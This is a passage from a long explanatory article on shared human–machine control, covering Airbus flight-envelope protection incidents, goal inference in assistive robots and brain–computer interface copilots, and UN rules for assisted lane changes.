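It also cannot show how much of the gain came from protection. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) puts the ten-year average rate at which accidents of all kinds destroy aircraft at 0.09 per million flights for generation 4, against 0.44 for generation 3. The newer aircraft do much better in all kinds of accident, including those that these limits don't address. They are younger and have other newer equipment, and Airbus partly credits safety culture for falling accident rates.

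Airbus's accident count leaves out test, training and acceptance flights, so it excludes an A320 that stalled near Perpignan in 2008 during checks required by its lease. The crash killed all seven people on board. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's summary of the French findings, ice had blocked the angle-of-attack sensors without the crew knowing, and the crew lost control during low-speed checks. A sensor stuck at a low angle cannot register an approaching stall, so the stall protection may not activate.

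### Full back stick over the Hudson

On 15 January 2009 US Airways flight 1549, an A320, struck a flock of geese after leaving LaGuardia Airport in New York and lost almost all thrust in both engines. The captain landed it on the Hudson River about three and a half minutes later, and all 155 people on board survived. The accident is famous for the pilots' skill, but it also shows a hard limit operating in the last seconds of an emergency.

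A pilot landing on water raises the nose just before touchdown, a manoeuvre called a flare, to slow the descent. *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes one such landing. The angle-of-attack protection was active from 150 feet down. The captain began pulling back on the stick at about 100 feet and held it against its rear stop for the last two seconds before touchdown. The aircraft met the water at an angle of attack between 13° and 14°, although the maximum for its weight and flap setting was 17.5°. An Airbus simulation showed that the software had weakened his command, leaving about 3.5° unused.

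The flight manual explained that a gentle pull to the rear stop would not take the aircraft past the maximum angle. But under certain conditions, other features of the protection could reduce the effect of a pull and keep the aircraft from reaching that maximum. Airbus's training did not cover these features, and the NTSB recommended that pilots learn about them in ground school.

Without the attenuation, the pilot's pull might have softened the landing, but the NTSB did not establish by how much. The aircraft was descending at 12.5 feet (3.8 metres) per second when it hit, and the impact damaged the rear fuselage. The FAA's *Airbus SAS A320-214*, an account by the US aviation regulator, says the protection "inhibited the flare". The NTSB put more weight on low airspeed, which had already used up most of the available angle of attack, and judged that the aircraft gave its maximum performance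 for its condition. In later simulator trials, pilots tried 12 times to touch down at the shallow angle assumed in the aircraft's certification. Only one attempt succeeded, by a test pilot using a special technique.

The protection also helped by letting the captain pull the sidestick fully back with no risk of stalling just above the river. According to NTSB's *US Airways Flight 1549 Accident Board Findings*, he preserved the protection by starting the auxiliary power unit, a small generator in the tail, before reaching that step in the checklist. This maintained electrical power and kept the aircraft in normal law.

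All the angle-of-attack data were correct in this case, but the captain wrongly believed that he was flying at a safe speed. In the last 200 feet, he was 15 to 19 knots below the lowest speed that gives a proper margin above the stall. The A320 has a spoken low-speed warning, but ground-proximity alerts take priority over it, and 15 of those sounded during the last 300 feet. He was already aiming for the river, so these alerts were of no use to him, and they probably silenced the low-speed warning he needed.

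### Two frozen sensors near Pamplona

The protection, which weakened a correct command in the Hudson landing, issued a wrong one over northern Spain on 5 November 2014. An A321 with 109 people on board was climbing out of Bilbao when two of its three angle-of-attack sensors froze in position. BFU's *Interim Report* (2015), by Germany's air accident investigators, explains why the computers accepted the frozen sensors' readings.

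The flight control computers compare all three sensors and reject one that differs too much from the average. This works well if a single sensor fails. Here the two frozen sensors both read about 4.5°, so the computers rejected the one that still worked.

A reading of 4.5° is harmless in itself, but the alpha-protection threshold falls as an aircraft approaches the speed of sound, because the wing then stalls at a smaller angle. As the A321 sped up, its threshold fell to 4.2°, below the frozen reading. When the co-pilot disconnected the autopilot, the protection immediately pushed the nose down to reduce a falsely measured angle of attack. It kept pushing because the reading stayed frozen.

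The co-pilot pulled the stick as far as three-quarters of the way back, but the aircraft was soon descending at 4,000 feet per minute. After about 45 seconds the commander took over and pulled the stick all the way back. The aircraft then levelled off at about 27,000 feet, having lost some 4,000 feet. From then on, the crew had to keep the stick about two-thirds of the way back to fly level.

The angle-of-attack law explains the odd stick position. Past the threshold, the stick position sets a target angle between the threshold and the maximum, and the nose stops dropping only when that target matches the measured angle. Because the measurement was stuck at 4.5°, the pilot had to hold the stick where the target was also 4.5°. This was possible when the dive began because the maximum was then 5.8°. But the maximum falls as speed increases, and if it falls below the frozen reading, no stick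 position is enough. Airbus warned operators the following month that even full back stick might not stop the nose from dropping.

The crew had no checklist for the problem. They exchanged text messages with the airline's technicians, who worked out that two sensors might have frozen. The crew first switched off the air data unit fed by the good sensor, which changed nothing because the computers had already rejected that sensor's readings. Nearly an hour after the dive, they switched off a unit fed by a frozen sensor. That put the aircraft into alternate law, which has no angle-of-attack protection, so the commander could stop pulling. They landed safely at their destination.

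The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus Airplanes* says the pitch-down happened "per design", and every step of the software's logic did work as intended. But the activation was false, and unlike a driver with brake assist, the co-pilot could not end it by letting go, because the aircraft dived when his stick was in the centre. In December 2014 regulators ordered airlines to give crews a procedure for switching off two of the three air data units, and in 2015 *AD 2015-0087*, from the European regulator EASA, ordered airlines to replace the sensors.

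The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) on Boeing's 737 MAX acted without a pilot's command. It moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down when the angle of attack read high in manual flight with the flaps retracted. The original version relied on one sensor at a time. False readings triggered it repeatedly on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people. Pilots could oppose it with the trim switches on the control column, but it started again a few seconds after they released them. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual before the first crash, so the Lion Air crew had no reason to know it existed. The revised version compares two sensors and acts only once each time the angle rises.

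### Too much response: American Airlines 587

A machine can also carry out a pilot's command literally and produce far too large a response. On 12 November 2001 American Airlines flight 587, an Airbus A300-600, lost its tail fin shortly after taking off from New York and crashed, killing 260 people on board and five on the ground. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2004) attributes the break to the first officer's "unnecessary and excessive rudder pedal inputs", which swung the rudder from side to side until the fin failed.

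The A300-600 is an older design without Airbus's later envelope protection, but a device reduced its maximum rudder travel as speed rose. NTSB's *Previous Safety Recommendations Related to the Circumstances of the Flight 903 Accident* (2022) gives the limits as 30° at up to 165 knots, 9.3° at 250 knots and 3.5° at 395 knots. The device also shortened the pedals' travel. At 250 knots the pedal reached its stop after roughly a third of its low-speed travel, so a short, light push commanded all the rudder travel available. Each degree of rudder also produced about 2.3 times as much force as at 165 knots, because aerodynamic force grows with the square of speed.

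Other designs keep the full pedal travel at all speeds but reduce how far each centimetre of travel moves the rudder, so a pilot has to work harder to swing it fully from side to side. According to a report by Ronald Hess, described in AVweb's *…And Sensitive Points About Sensitivity…*, the A300-600's pedals at that speed were seven times as sensitive as the Boeing 767's and ten times as sensitive as those of earlier A300 models. Brake-assist regulations cap amplification, but the NTSB found no certification standard for rudder-pedal sensitivity.

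The rudder limiter also gave less protection than pilots believed. Engineers had designed the structure for a single full input followed by a return to steady flight, not for a series of full reversals. One American Airlines manager said most of the airline's pilots thought that alternating full rudder was safe below a published "manoeuvring speed". In its findings on the crash, the NTSB (2022) said pilots had not been adequately trained in what the pedals did at high speed or how the limiter worked. FlightGlobal's *Safety board publishes study of 2001 American Airlines accident* reported that Airbus blamed the airline's training. The NTSB named both the rudder system and the training as contributing factors.

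The A320 and the A300-600 thus failed their pilots in opposite ways. In the Hudson landing, the aircraft responded to a full pull with less than the captain asked for. Over New York, a small push caused a stronger response than the first officer could safely control. Neither pilot had learned in advance how the response would differ from normal.

### Making a limit felt

Airbus sidesticks are passive, so their resistance does not change as the aircraft nears a limit. Lombaerts and colleagues tested a stick that stiffens as the aircraft approaches a stall and vibrates if the speed falls further. A tight turn can raise the stall speed faster than a pilot can react, so the computer predicts speed and load a short time ahead and gives the warning earlier.

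One design combined the stick with limits that the computer recalculates in flight and shows on the main display. Fixed limits are set for an ice-free wing, but ice makes a wing stall at a smaller angle of attack. In one simulated approach with standard software, ice lowered the true stall angle to well below the software's limit, and the pilot briefly exceeded the stall angle while still inside the range the software was supposed to keep safe. The largest safe bank angle also fell by more than 10°, and nothing in the cockpit showed the change.

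Seven airline pilots flew the icing approach and a second approach through windshear (a sudden change in wind), each with both the standard and the new equipment. In icing, they stayed significantly further from the limits of angle of attack, speed and bank with the new equipment. They also moved the stick more slowly, which suggests a lower workload. In windshear, the new equipment made no measurable difference because the pilots followed the recovery procedure they had practised for years.

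Pilots ranked the speed limit on the display as the most useful addition, followed by the speed limit felt through the stick. They reported slightly more confidence in knowing the true limits from the stick (7.8 out of 10) than from the protections in the control law (7.1), but with only seven pilots, that gap means little. The experiment also changed the stick, display and control law together, so the stick's contribution cannot be isolated. Recalculated limits also need more measurements and estimates than fixed ones, including wind data that the simulation assumed the aircraft would have. If those inputs were wrong, as they were near Pamplona, the pilot would feel a false limit through the stick.

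### What keeps the pilot in charge

A hard limit doesn't by itself take control away from the pilot. The captain of flight 1549 chose the river and the moment to flare, and his stick still raised the nose. It matters more whether the pilot can predict the aircraft's response. A pilot who knows beforehand that a full pull may give less than the maximum angle at low speed can start the manoeuvre with more speed, but it is too late to use that information 50 feet above the water.

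The pilot also has to notice the limit in time. The A320 family marks the start of angle-of-attack protection with a black and amber strip on the speed scale. Near Pamplona, the commander saw the strip climb unusually fast before the dive, the first sign that something was wrong. The captain over the Hudson had the same strip but was busy looking for somewhere to land. A limit shown only on a screen is easy to miss in the emergencies where it matters most, so sticks that convey it by touch are worth testing further.

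When the software is wrong, the pilot needs a quick and familiar way to bypass it. Evans reported that a single guarded switch on the 777 gives the pilot direct control, and that Airbus had no equivalent. The A321 crew could remove the protection only by switching off the right sensor unit, which took them and the technicians almost an hour to find. Removing the protection puts the aircraft in alternate law, where nothing stops the pilot from stalling it. That risk is reasonable for a crew who know they have taken it, and the emergency procedure issued after Pamplona lets crews remove the protection within minutes.

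## Assistive robots and brain implants: inferring a goal from a weak signal

Many people with severe paralysis cannot give a machine a signal as precise as a pilot's push on a sidestick. Gopinath and Argall (2020), in *Active Intent Disambiguation for Shared Control Robots*, tested a robot arm that users can steer with three switches in a headrest. The arm's hand can move along three axes and rotate about three. The left and right switches drive one of these movements at a time, and the back switch steps through seven control modes, so picking up a cup can take many presses.

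Brain and muscle signals are also unreliable. In *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications*, Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2025) describe them as noisy and highly variable, both between people and within one person. This applies especially to electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. Brain implants pick up a clearer signal but require surgery. With either method, the machine may interpret a signal as "left" when the user meant something else.

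In shared autonomy, the machine estimates the user's goal from their commands and adds its own movements towards that goal. The user no longer has to specify every movement, but a wrong estimate produces a false activation, which does more harm when the help is stronger.

### From commands to a belief

A common method works as follows:

1. The robot lists the candidate goals, such as the objects within reach.
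2. It gives each goal a starting probability, usually the same for all.
3. When a command arrives, it calculates how likely the user would be to send that command if each goal in turn were the true one.
4. It multiplies each goal's probability by that likelihood and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Engineers call the resulting set of probabilities the robot's belief.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 with every new command.

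Step 3 needs a model of the user. Aronson and Short (2024), in *Control-Theoretic Analysis of Shared Control Systems*, give a common one:

p(u | g) ∝ exp(β × Q_g(u))

where Q_g(u) measures how good command u is for reaching goal g, and β is the user's assumed reliability. At β = 0 the model treats commands as random, and at very high β it treats them as almost perfect.

Other systems use a neural network trained to map recorded signals directly to intentions. According to Farhadi and colleagues, these networks can be very accurate with enough training data, but they perform poorly on intentions missing from that data.

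### Two cups and a confident wrong guess

Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, divide assistance into predicting what the user wants and arbitrating between the user's command and the robot's. They arbitrate by blending:

u = (1 − α)·u_human + α·u_robot

where u_robot is the command that would take the arm towards the predicted goal. This is the weighted sum used for shared steering, with α in place of 1 − λ. In many systems α rises with the robot's confidence in its prediction.

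Suppose there are two cups on a table, and the robot assumes that 80 per cent of the user's commands point towards the cup they want. Each "left" then multiplies the odds on the left cup by 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, and each "right" divides them by 4. With Gopinath and Argall's settings for α, applied to two goals, the robot has no control until the probability of one cup reaches 60 per cent. The robot's share of control then rises to 0.7 when that probability reaches 70 per cent, and stays there.

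The user wants the right cup but first steers left to get around a glass:

| Command | Odds, left to right | Belief in left cup | α | Arm's movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 4 to 1 | 80% | 0.7 | Left, full speed |
| Left | 16 to 1 | 94% | 0.7 | Left, full speed |
| Left | 64 to 1 | 98% | 0.7 | Left, full speed |
| Right | 16 to 1 | 94% | 0.7 | Left, 40% speed |
| Right | 4 to 1 | 80% | 0.7 | Left, 40% speed |
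| Right | 1 to 1 | 50% | 0 | Right, full speed |
| Right | 1 to 4 | 20% | 0.7 | Right, full speed, with help |

During the first two corrections, the arm keeps moving towards the wrong cup because the user contributes 0.3 to the right and the robot 0.7 to the left. The third correction turns the arm around, and after the fourth, the robot helps move it towards the correct cup. This assumes that the machine reads every correction properly. If it misreads one in five, the user needs nearly seven commands on average to get the robot's help.

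Aronson and Short show that this kind of update adds up evidence without limit, so the effort needed to change the robot's estimate is proportional to the effort spent on the earlier goal. After ten "left" commands, the user would need eleven "right" ones to get help with the right cup. But α reached its maximum at the first command, so the user can't tell from the arm's movement that the estimate is becoming harder to reverse.

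They suggest multiplying the accumulated evidence by a factor k, between 0 and 1, before adding each new command. With k = 0.5, the odds in this example never exceed 16 to 1, and two corrections are always enough to make the robot help towards the right cup. But noise also has more effect. In the original version, one misread command after three good ones only slows the arm. With k = 0.5, the same misread command brings the odds back to almost even, so the robot stops helping and the arm follows that command at full speed.

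In an earlier experiment, reported in *Assistive Teleoperation for Manipulation Tasks*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2012) tested how people cope when a robot guesses their goal wrongly. Eight students steered a robot with tracked movements of their own arms and reached for the farther of two objects. In half the tasks, the robot aimed for the correct object. In the other half, it aimed for whichever object was nearer the hand, which at first was the wrong one. A "timid" mode gave more help as confidence in the guess rose but never took over, while an "aggressive" mode took control once confidence passed a minimum.

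Tasks took about 28 seconds on average. They took 30.1 seconds longer when the robot aimed wrongly than when it aimed correctly, and 19.4 seconds longer in aggressive mode than in timid mode. But when the task was hard and the robot was right, aggressive help was faster for every user, and all of them preferred it. When the robot was wrong, they clearly preferred timid help. On easy tasks with a correct robot, users were split, and some chose the slightly slower timid mode because they felt more in control.

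The experiment made the robot wrong half the time, and the overall penalty for aggressive help depends on that choice, so it doesn't show which mode suits a robot that rarely errs. Still, after users had seen the robot make a mistake, they distrusted the aggressive mode and could not tell from its movements whether it was right, a problem that timing alone would not have revealed.

### Helping before one goal is clear

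A blending robot with the settings above gives no help while the two cups are equally likely. Javdani and colleagues' method, which Aronson and Short analyse, can help straight away. It chooses the action with the highest expected value across all the goals:

a = the action that maximises Σ p(g) × Q_g(a)

Suppose both cups are 3 units ahead of the hand, one 1 unit to the left and the other 1 unit to the right. If both are equally likely to be the goal, the sideways pulls cancel and the arm moves straight ahead, which is progress towards either cup. If the probability of the left cup rises to 80 per cent, the arm heads 11° to the left, while the cup is at 18°. An early wrong guess therefore does little harm, because most of the movement is useful for both cups.

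This method, known as hindsight optimisation, values each action as if the true goal will become known immediately afterwards. That makes the calculation manageable, but it means the robot never moves just to find out which cup the user wants.

The method reduces the time and effort needed to reach a goal, yet users have remained dissatisfied with it. Aronson and Short suggest this is because users control the arm only indirectly. In open space, the arm moves towards the average position of the goals, weighted by their probabilities. If two cups are equally likely to be the goal, this point is midway between them. The user's commands only shift the invisible point, and the arm follows it. Aronson and Short compare this to controlling a car's speed only through cruise control.

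When the assistance alone drives the arm, the arm also cannot leave the region that the goals enclose. With two cups, this region is the line between them, so no number of commands would bring the hand back to the user's lap. The robot's list of goals works as a hard limit, like those of an Airbus, but without a safety reason. With blending, the user's own command directly contributes to the movement whenever α is below 1.

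People also change how they give commands once they notice what the assistance is doing. In Aronson and Short's *Intentional User Adaptation to Shared Control Assistance* (2024), participants identified changes in the robot's behaviour and worked out strategies to improve their scores. In a second study, in a public space, people managed to pick up a cup even though the assistance steered them towards the wrong goals. Their input still determined the outcome, but such adaptation can mislead goal inference. A model that assumes people steer straight for their goal will take a push to the left as a sign that the user wants the left cup, when the user may only be counteracting the robot's pull to the right.

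### Copilots that correct each action

Newer designs can correct the user's action without first choosing a goal. McMahan, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Shared Autonomy with IDA*, built on a copilot that uses diffusion, a technique in which a neural network learns to remove random noise. They made theirs in four steps:

1. They trained an expert controller in a simulator, where it knew the goal.
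2. They recorded 10 million of its actions, with the situation in which it took each one, and deleted all information about the goal.
3. They added noise to the recorded actions and trained a network to recover the originals.
4. In use, the copilot adds some noise to the person's action and then removes it, which turns the action into one that an expert might have taken.

The amount of noise in step 4 determines how the person and the AI share control. More noise makes the final action more expert but less like the one the person chose.

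A copilot that is always active can prevent good commands from working. In one simulation, software acting as an expert user controlled a two-jointed arm and reached 18.8 targets per minute without the copilot, but none with it. McMahan and colleagues suggest that the copilot may have been unable to infer the exact target from the user's actions.

They therefore let the copilot intervene only when its action is better than the person's for every possible goal. For each goal, the system scores +1 if the copilot's action has a higher expected value than the person's and −1 if it has a lower one. It replaces the person's action only if the average score across all goals is exactly 1.

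With the two cups, suppose the user moves right and the copilot proposes left. The copilot's action is better for the left cup and worse for the right one, so its average advantage is 0 and the system keeps the user's command. If the user's command would drive the hand into the table, the copilot's alternative is better for both cups and replaces it. This resembles envelope protection in an aircraft.

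With this rule, the simulated expert again reached 18.8 targets per minute, and a user whose commands were sometimes random improved from 1.6 to 3.3. Eight people then played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a marked landing zone. Each played 90 rounds in each mode without knowing which mode was active.

| Control | Landed on target | Crashed | Landed off target | Ran out of time |
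|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 14.0% | 85.8% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Copilot always active | 68.2% | 3.6% | 14.4% | 13.8% |
| Copilot intervenes | 91.7% | 8.2% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

These players crashed most of the time without help, so the copilot supplied much of the skill. But the landing zone moved between rounds, and the copilot could infer its location only from the player's commands. The constantly active copilot crashed least often, but in more than a quarter of rounds it landed the craft in the wrong place or kept it from landing. The intervening copilot almost never did either. Players also rated it easier to use and said it gave them more control.

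The rule needs a set of possible goals and a good estimate of each action's value, which came from an expert trained in simulation. In the simulated arm task, performance stayed fairly good when the software used nearby positions as stand-in goals. A person whose real goal is missing from the set has less protection, because the copilot may replace an action that serves that goal well.

### A copilot for a brain–computer interface

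Two of the same researchers also worked on Lee, Lee and colleagues' *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025). A brain–computer interface turns brain activity into commands for a device. UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) explains that this one is wearable and needs no implant. One part of the system decodes the user's EEG, while the AI copilot infers the user's goal and helps move a cursor or robot arm.

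Particle.news' online summary, *UCLA Study Shows AI 'Co‑Pilot' Makes Wearable BCI Faster*, reports that four people moved a cursor to eight targets and used a robot arm to move four blocks, and that all four finished faster with the copilot. The study's abstract, which Special Education Today reproduces, reports that a participant with paralysis hit targets at 3.9 times the unaided rate. With the copilot, this participant could also use the robot arm to move randomly chosen blocks to random locations, which was impossible without it.

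The 3.9-fold gain measures the user and the copilot together. Choosing one of eight equally likely targets takes only three bits of information, and a copilot that knows where the targets are could supply the path, the speed and the stop. It could raise the hit rate by straightening a wobbly path towards a target that the user's signal had already made clear, or by rushing to likely targets and trying another after each mistake. In the second case, much of the selection would come from the copilot's prior knowledge. Feeding the copilot scrambled EEG would help to distinguish the two, because any remaining successes could not have come from the user.

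The arm task is better evidence that the user's signal mattered. If an experimenter picks one of four blocks at random, a copilot working without the user's signal would choose the right one only a quarter of the time. The copilot may have supplied nearly all the movement, but it could not have determined from the scene alone which block to move or where to put it. Brake assist divides the work between driver and car in a similar way.

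The study's only participant with paralysis has paraplegia, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis* (2025). Paraplegia usually leaves the arms working, so the result may not carry over to people who cannot use their arms, who would benefit most. Giving the robot more autonomy can also weaken people's sense of control, even as it improves task success, according to earlier research cited in *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces*.

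### Asking, showing and waiting

A robot that cannot tell which goal the user wants can try to get a more informative signal. If two cups stand side by side, moving the hand left or right reveals which one the user wants, while moving it up or down does not. Gopinath and Argall gave users a button that makes the robot simulate a short movement in each direction, predict how these movements would change the probability it assigns to each goal, and switch to the control mode that would best separate the goals.

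Eight people tried the button with a robot arm, using either a joystick or the headrest switches. They reached for one of five objects, or poured out a cup and put it down. The button significantly reduced the total number of button presses with the headrest, but with the joystick the extra requests cancelled out the reduction. Task times did not differ significantly. Users completed 148 of 160 trials with the button available and 94 of 96 without it, and all but one of the failures came in the pouring task.

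The headrest users may have saved presses mainly because one press took them straight to a useful mode, instead of making them step through the modes in order. Better goal inference may not explain the saving, since the robot's average share of control was not significantly different with the button (0.27) and without it (0.25).

The robot can also show the user the goal it has inferred. In *Visualization of Intended Assistance for Acceptance of Shared Control*, Brooks and Szafir (2020) had 27 people grasp objects with a robot arm while wearing an augmented-reality headset. One group saw nothing about the robot's plans, another saw a sphere around the inferred goal object, and a third saw both the sphere and the arm's planned path.

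People who saw no plans kept their hands off the controls for 33 per cent of each successful grasp. With the sphere alone the figure was 39 per cent, which was not a significant change, but with the sphere and path together it was 58 per cent. Ratings of the robot's predictability followed the same pattern, at 2.2, 2.3 and 3.2 out of 5. Knowing the goal was apparently not enough, perhaps because an arm can take a strange-looking route to the right object. The experiment measured willingness to hand over control, so it doesn't show whether the display helps people to catch a wrong guess.

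These designs also respond differently when the user stops giving commands. In Brooks and Szafir's system, once a goal's probability passes 50 per cent, the arm keeps moving towards it after the user lets go of the controls. Gopinath and Argall's robot gradually returns to treating all goals as equally likely, so its help fades. Gopinath and Argall chose this because their users often pause out of fatigue, because of their impairment or to switch modes, and such pauses don't mean that the user wants the robot to carry on.

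Gopinath and Argall's robot starts helping at low confidence. With five objects, it takes its full 70 per cent share of control once one object reaches a probability of 28 per cent, compared with 20 per cent by chance. A higher threshold would make it wait for clearer evidence, but it would also fail to activate more often when it should. A robot can also return full control to the user when none of its candidate goals explains the user's commands, and let the user teach it the new goal.

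### Proposals and permission as actions

Asking takes time and attention, so a robot needs a way to decide when a question is worthwhile. In *From Proposal to Execution*, Shekhar, Jeanpierre and Mouaddib (2026) model advice, requests for authorisation and human responses as actions. The robot can act, advise, request authorisation or do nothing. A separate step then evaluates its proposal, using rules that depend on how much autonomy the robot has and how attentive the person is. If the person accepts advice, they carry it out themselves. If they authorise a request, the robot acts, and if they refuse, control passes to them.

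Their example is a choice between three bridges. The person thinks short-term and would choose a safe bridge worth 16.6 points. The robot thinks long-term and, acting alone, would take a bridge worth about 120. It can also advise a third bridge, worth about 132 if the person agrees to cross it. If ρ is the probability of agreement, advice is worth

V = 132ρ + 16.6(1 − ρ)

This exceeds 120 when ρ is above about 0.90, so the robot should advise an attentive person but act alone if the person is likely to refuse.

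That threshold depends heavily on whose rewards are counted. The 120 includes an immediate reward of 20 for the robot, but the same bridge takes 15 points from the person. If we count only the person's rewards and value the future as highly as the robot does, the robot's choice is worth about 85, the safe bridge 23 and the advised bridge 132. Giving advice is then better than acting alone if the chance that the person agrees is above about 57 per cent. A robot that counts its own rewards will therefore bypass the person more often than the person's interests justify.

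Shekhar and colleagues also ran the model in a simulated grid with three bridges. Just above the advised bridge, the simulated person's chance of agreeing to cross rose from 47 per cent at the lowest level of attention to 86 per cent at the highest. The best policy was for the robot to advise crossing only at the two highest levels, because inattention also affects how well the person carries out the crossing. No real people took part, and the simulation assumed that the robot could observe attention directly, whereas a real robot would have to infer it.

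## One press, a held control or a confirmation

Like the designers of assistive robots, carmakers must decide whether a machine should ask before it acts. Several cars on sale can steer themselves into the next lane. In some, the driver orders the lane change with the indicator. In others, the car proposes it and the driver confirms, or the car starts it and the driver only watches. A driver who orders a lane change has to plan it, one who confirms it has to judge the car's plan, and one who only watches has to pay enough attention to notice a mistake in time.

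### Who starts the lane change

UN Regulation No. 171 covers systems that steer and control speed together for long periods while the driver supervises and stays responsible. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), the original text, sets different conditions depending on who starts a manoeuvre:

| Manoeuvre | What the driver does | What the system must do |
|---|---|---|
| Driver-initiated | Commands it without being asked | Start only when it is safe |
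| Driver-confirmed | Accepts a proposal | Have a justifiable reason, show the proposal and leave enough time for an answer |
| System-initiated | Stays attentive | Give notice, where possible at least three seconds ahead |

The car may not start any of these while it is warning the driver to pay attention or if it detects a risk of collision in its path.

After a driver confirms a lane change, the car may move over only if the target lane is still clear and the reason for the manoeuvre still exists. If the driver agreed to overtake a lorry that has since turned off, the confirmation no longer applies.

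The car also has to check the gap behind. Suppose it is travelling at 100 km/h and another vehicle is approaching in the target lane at 130 km/h. The regulation assumes that the other driver begins braking at 3 m/s², 0.4 seconds after the car starts to cross the line. The gap must never shrink below the distance the car covers in one second. The closing speed is 8.3 m/s, so the smallest acceptable gap is

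8.3 × 0.4 + 8.3² / (2 × 3) + 27.8 × 1 ≈ 43 m

If the sensors have not had the other vehicle in full view for one second beforehand, the assumed delay rises to 1.4 seconds and the gap to about 51 metres. For a lane change the car proposed, the system must also aim not to make the other vehicle slow down at all, unless the traffic requires it.

The system may not propose crossing a line that drivers are forbidden to cross. When the driver orders the manoeuvre, however, the system need not ensure that it complies with traffic law, so a driver who orders one with the indicator must know the rules of that road. Either way, the driver can still call off the manoeuvre by turning the wheel, which must take no more than 50 newtons of effort.

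The original text leaves most of the rules for system-initiated manoeuvres blank. UNECE's *UN R171* (2024) proposed the first series of amendments, which was later adopted and aimed to allow these manoeuvres and let cars skip reminders to hold the wheel. According to GlobalAutoRegs, governments voted 41 to none for a separate supplement that deleted mentions of system-initiated manoeuvres to avoid misreadings.

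Governments adopted a second series in June 2026, as UNECE's *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026) records. UN vehicle rules usually take effect at least six months after adoption, which would mean early 2027. The European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety group, says in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules opens door* (2026) that cars will be able to overtake without the driver's confirmation, hands-off on motorways and hands-on on all other roads.

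Little evidence supports this step. UNECE's *UN R171* (2026) reports that China's representative asked whether anything showed that the earlier versions were safe enough, and that Norway's asked much the same. The chair of the drafting group replied that each series added new uses and was not meant to correct safety deficiencies, which did not answer the question. According to UNECE's *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026), Norway also objected that hands-off driving and system-initiated manoeuvres might bring assistance too close to automated driving, where the driver may stop supervising.

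When the car starts the manoeuvre, the driver contributes only attention, which the car can measure only from outward signs. ETSC argues that a driver can look at the road while thinking of something else, and the regulation's introduction acknowledges that monitoring systems cannot directly assess whether a driver's mind is on the task. The systems are also slow to treat a driver who looks away as unavailable. Under the original text, the car must prompt the driver to look back at the road within 5 seconds, escalate the warning within another 3, and begin its response to an unavailable driver within 10 more. At 130 km/h, a car covers 650 metres in those 18 seconds.

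### Confirming with a glance

BMW uses the driver's gaze as confirmation. According to BMW Group's *Smart, safe, symbiotic*, the iX3, when following a planned route, suggests a lane change before a motorway junction or exit. The driver accepts by glancing in the wing mirror and can keep both hands off the wheel at up to 130 km/h.

A driver should look in the mirror before changing lanes anyway, so the design also treats that look as permission. But a driver checking whether the lane is clear makes the same movement as one who has decided to go. A driver who sees a fast motorcycle in the mirror may therefore have already confirmed the lane change. Safety then depends on the car's own sensors and on how quickly the driver overrides the car.

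In *Shift the gaze*, Illgner, Miličić and Baumann, of BMW and Ulm University, looked for a more specific signal. They tested 124 BMW employees in a driving simulator. At junctions and roundabouts, one group confirmed each manoeuvre with the accelerator or a button. For the other group, an experimenter judged the driver's glances and released the car once the driver had looked in the required directions and the way seemed clear.

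When drivers meant to go, the share of them looking along the path ahead rose by about 6.5 percentage points a second, from four seconds before the car set off to four seconds after. At one roundabout, the car set off even though another vehicle had right of way, and the share fell by about 6.6 percentage points a second. All the drivers who met this error braked in time.

So gaze carries information about intent, but it may arrive too late to serve as a trigger, which has to separate "go" from "don't go" before the car moves. The measured period includes the seconds after the car had started moving, and some drivers may have looked away from the path because the car was making a mistake. No one in the experiment drove a car that set off in response to a shift of gaze.

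The researchers' second idea was to make withdrawal easier by keeping the assistance on after the driver brakes. Normally, even a cautious tap on the brake pedal switches this kind of assistance off. With the version that set off on attention alone, drivers braked in 24.6 per cent of potentially hazardous situations if the assistance stayed on afterwards, compared with 12.9 per cent if braking ended it. Illgner and colleagues conclude that attention-based systems benefit in particular. Their data better support a general benefit, because the statistical test found no difference between the two kinds of confirmation.

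### Whether drivers keep checking

Studies on real roads disagree about whether drivers still check for traffic when the car does the steering. In *Do Drivers Pay Attention during Highway-Based Automated Lane Changes*, Llaneras, Glaser and Glaser (2024) lent 12 people cars with General Motors' Super Cruise for ten days each. The cars attempted 510 lane changes on their own and 188 on the driver's command. Drivers checked their mirrors or looked over their shoulders in nearly all of them, and the number and length of these glances did not differ significantly from those in manual lane changes.

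*Visual Attention Patterns in Automated and Manual Lane Change Maneuvers* (Noonan, Gershon and colleagues, 2023) compared 2,473 motorway lane changes made by hand or with Tesla's automatic lane change, which the driver has to prompt. Drivers looked at the adjacent lane and over their shoulder more often when they did the steering themselves.

The Tesla result matters because those drivers checked less even though they had given an explicit command, which shows that a driver can give a command without the knowledge that should go with it. The Super Cruise study is reassuring about the first ten days, but with 12 drivers it could easily have missed a modest decline, and drivers may become less careful over months. The form of the confirmation may also matter. Illgner and colleagues cite earlier work in which drivers who confirmed a lane change on a touchscreen monitored the road less than those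 who confirmed it through the steering wheel.

Some carmakers keep drivers' hands involved by letting them steer within the lane without switching off the assistance. Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues (2025), in *Design intent gets lost in translation*, surveyed 1,260 owners of cars with partial automation. Ford and Nissan systems allowed this cooperative steering at the time, while those from Tesla and General Motors did not. Owners of the cooperative systems were more willing to steer towards one side of the lane in every scenario they saw on video. They were also more likely to want their hands on the wheel when a large vehicle was alongside.

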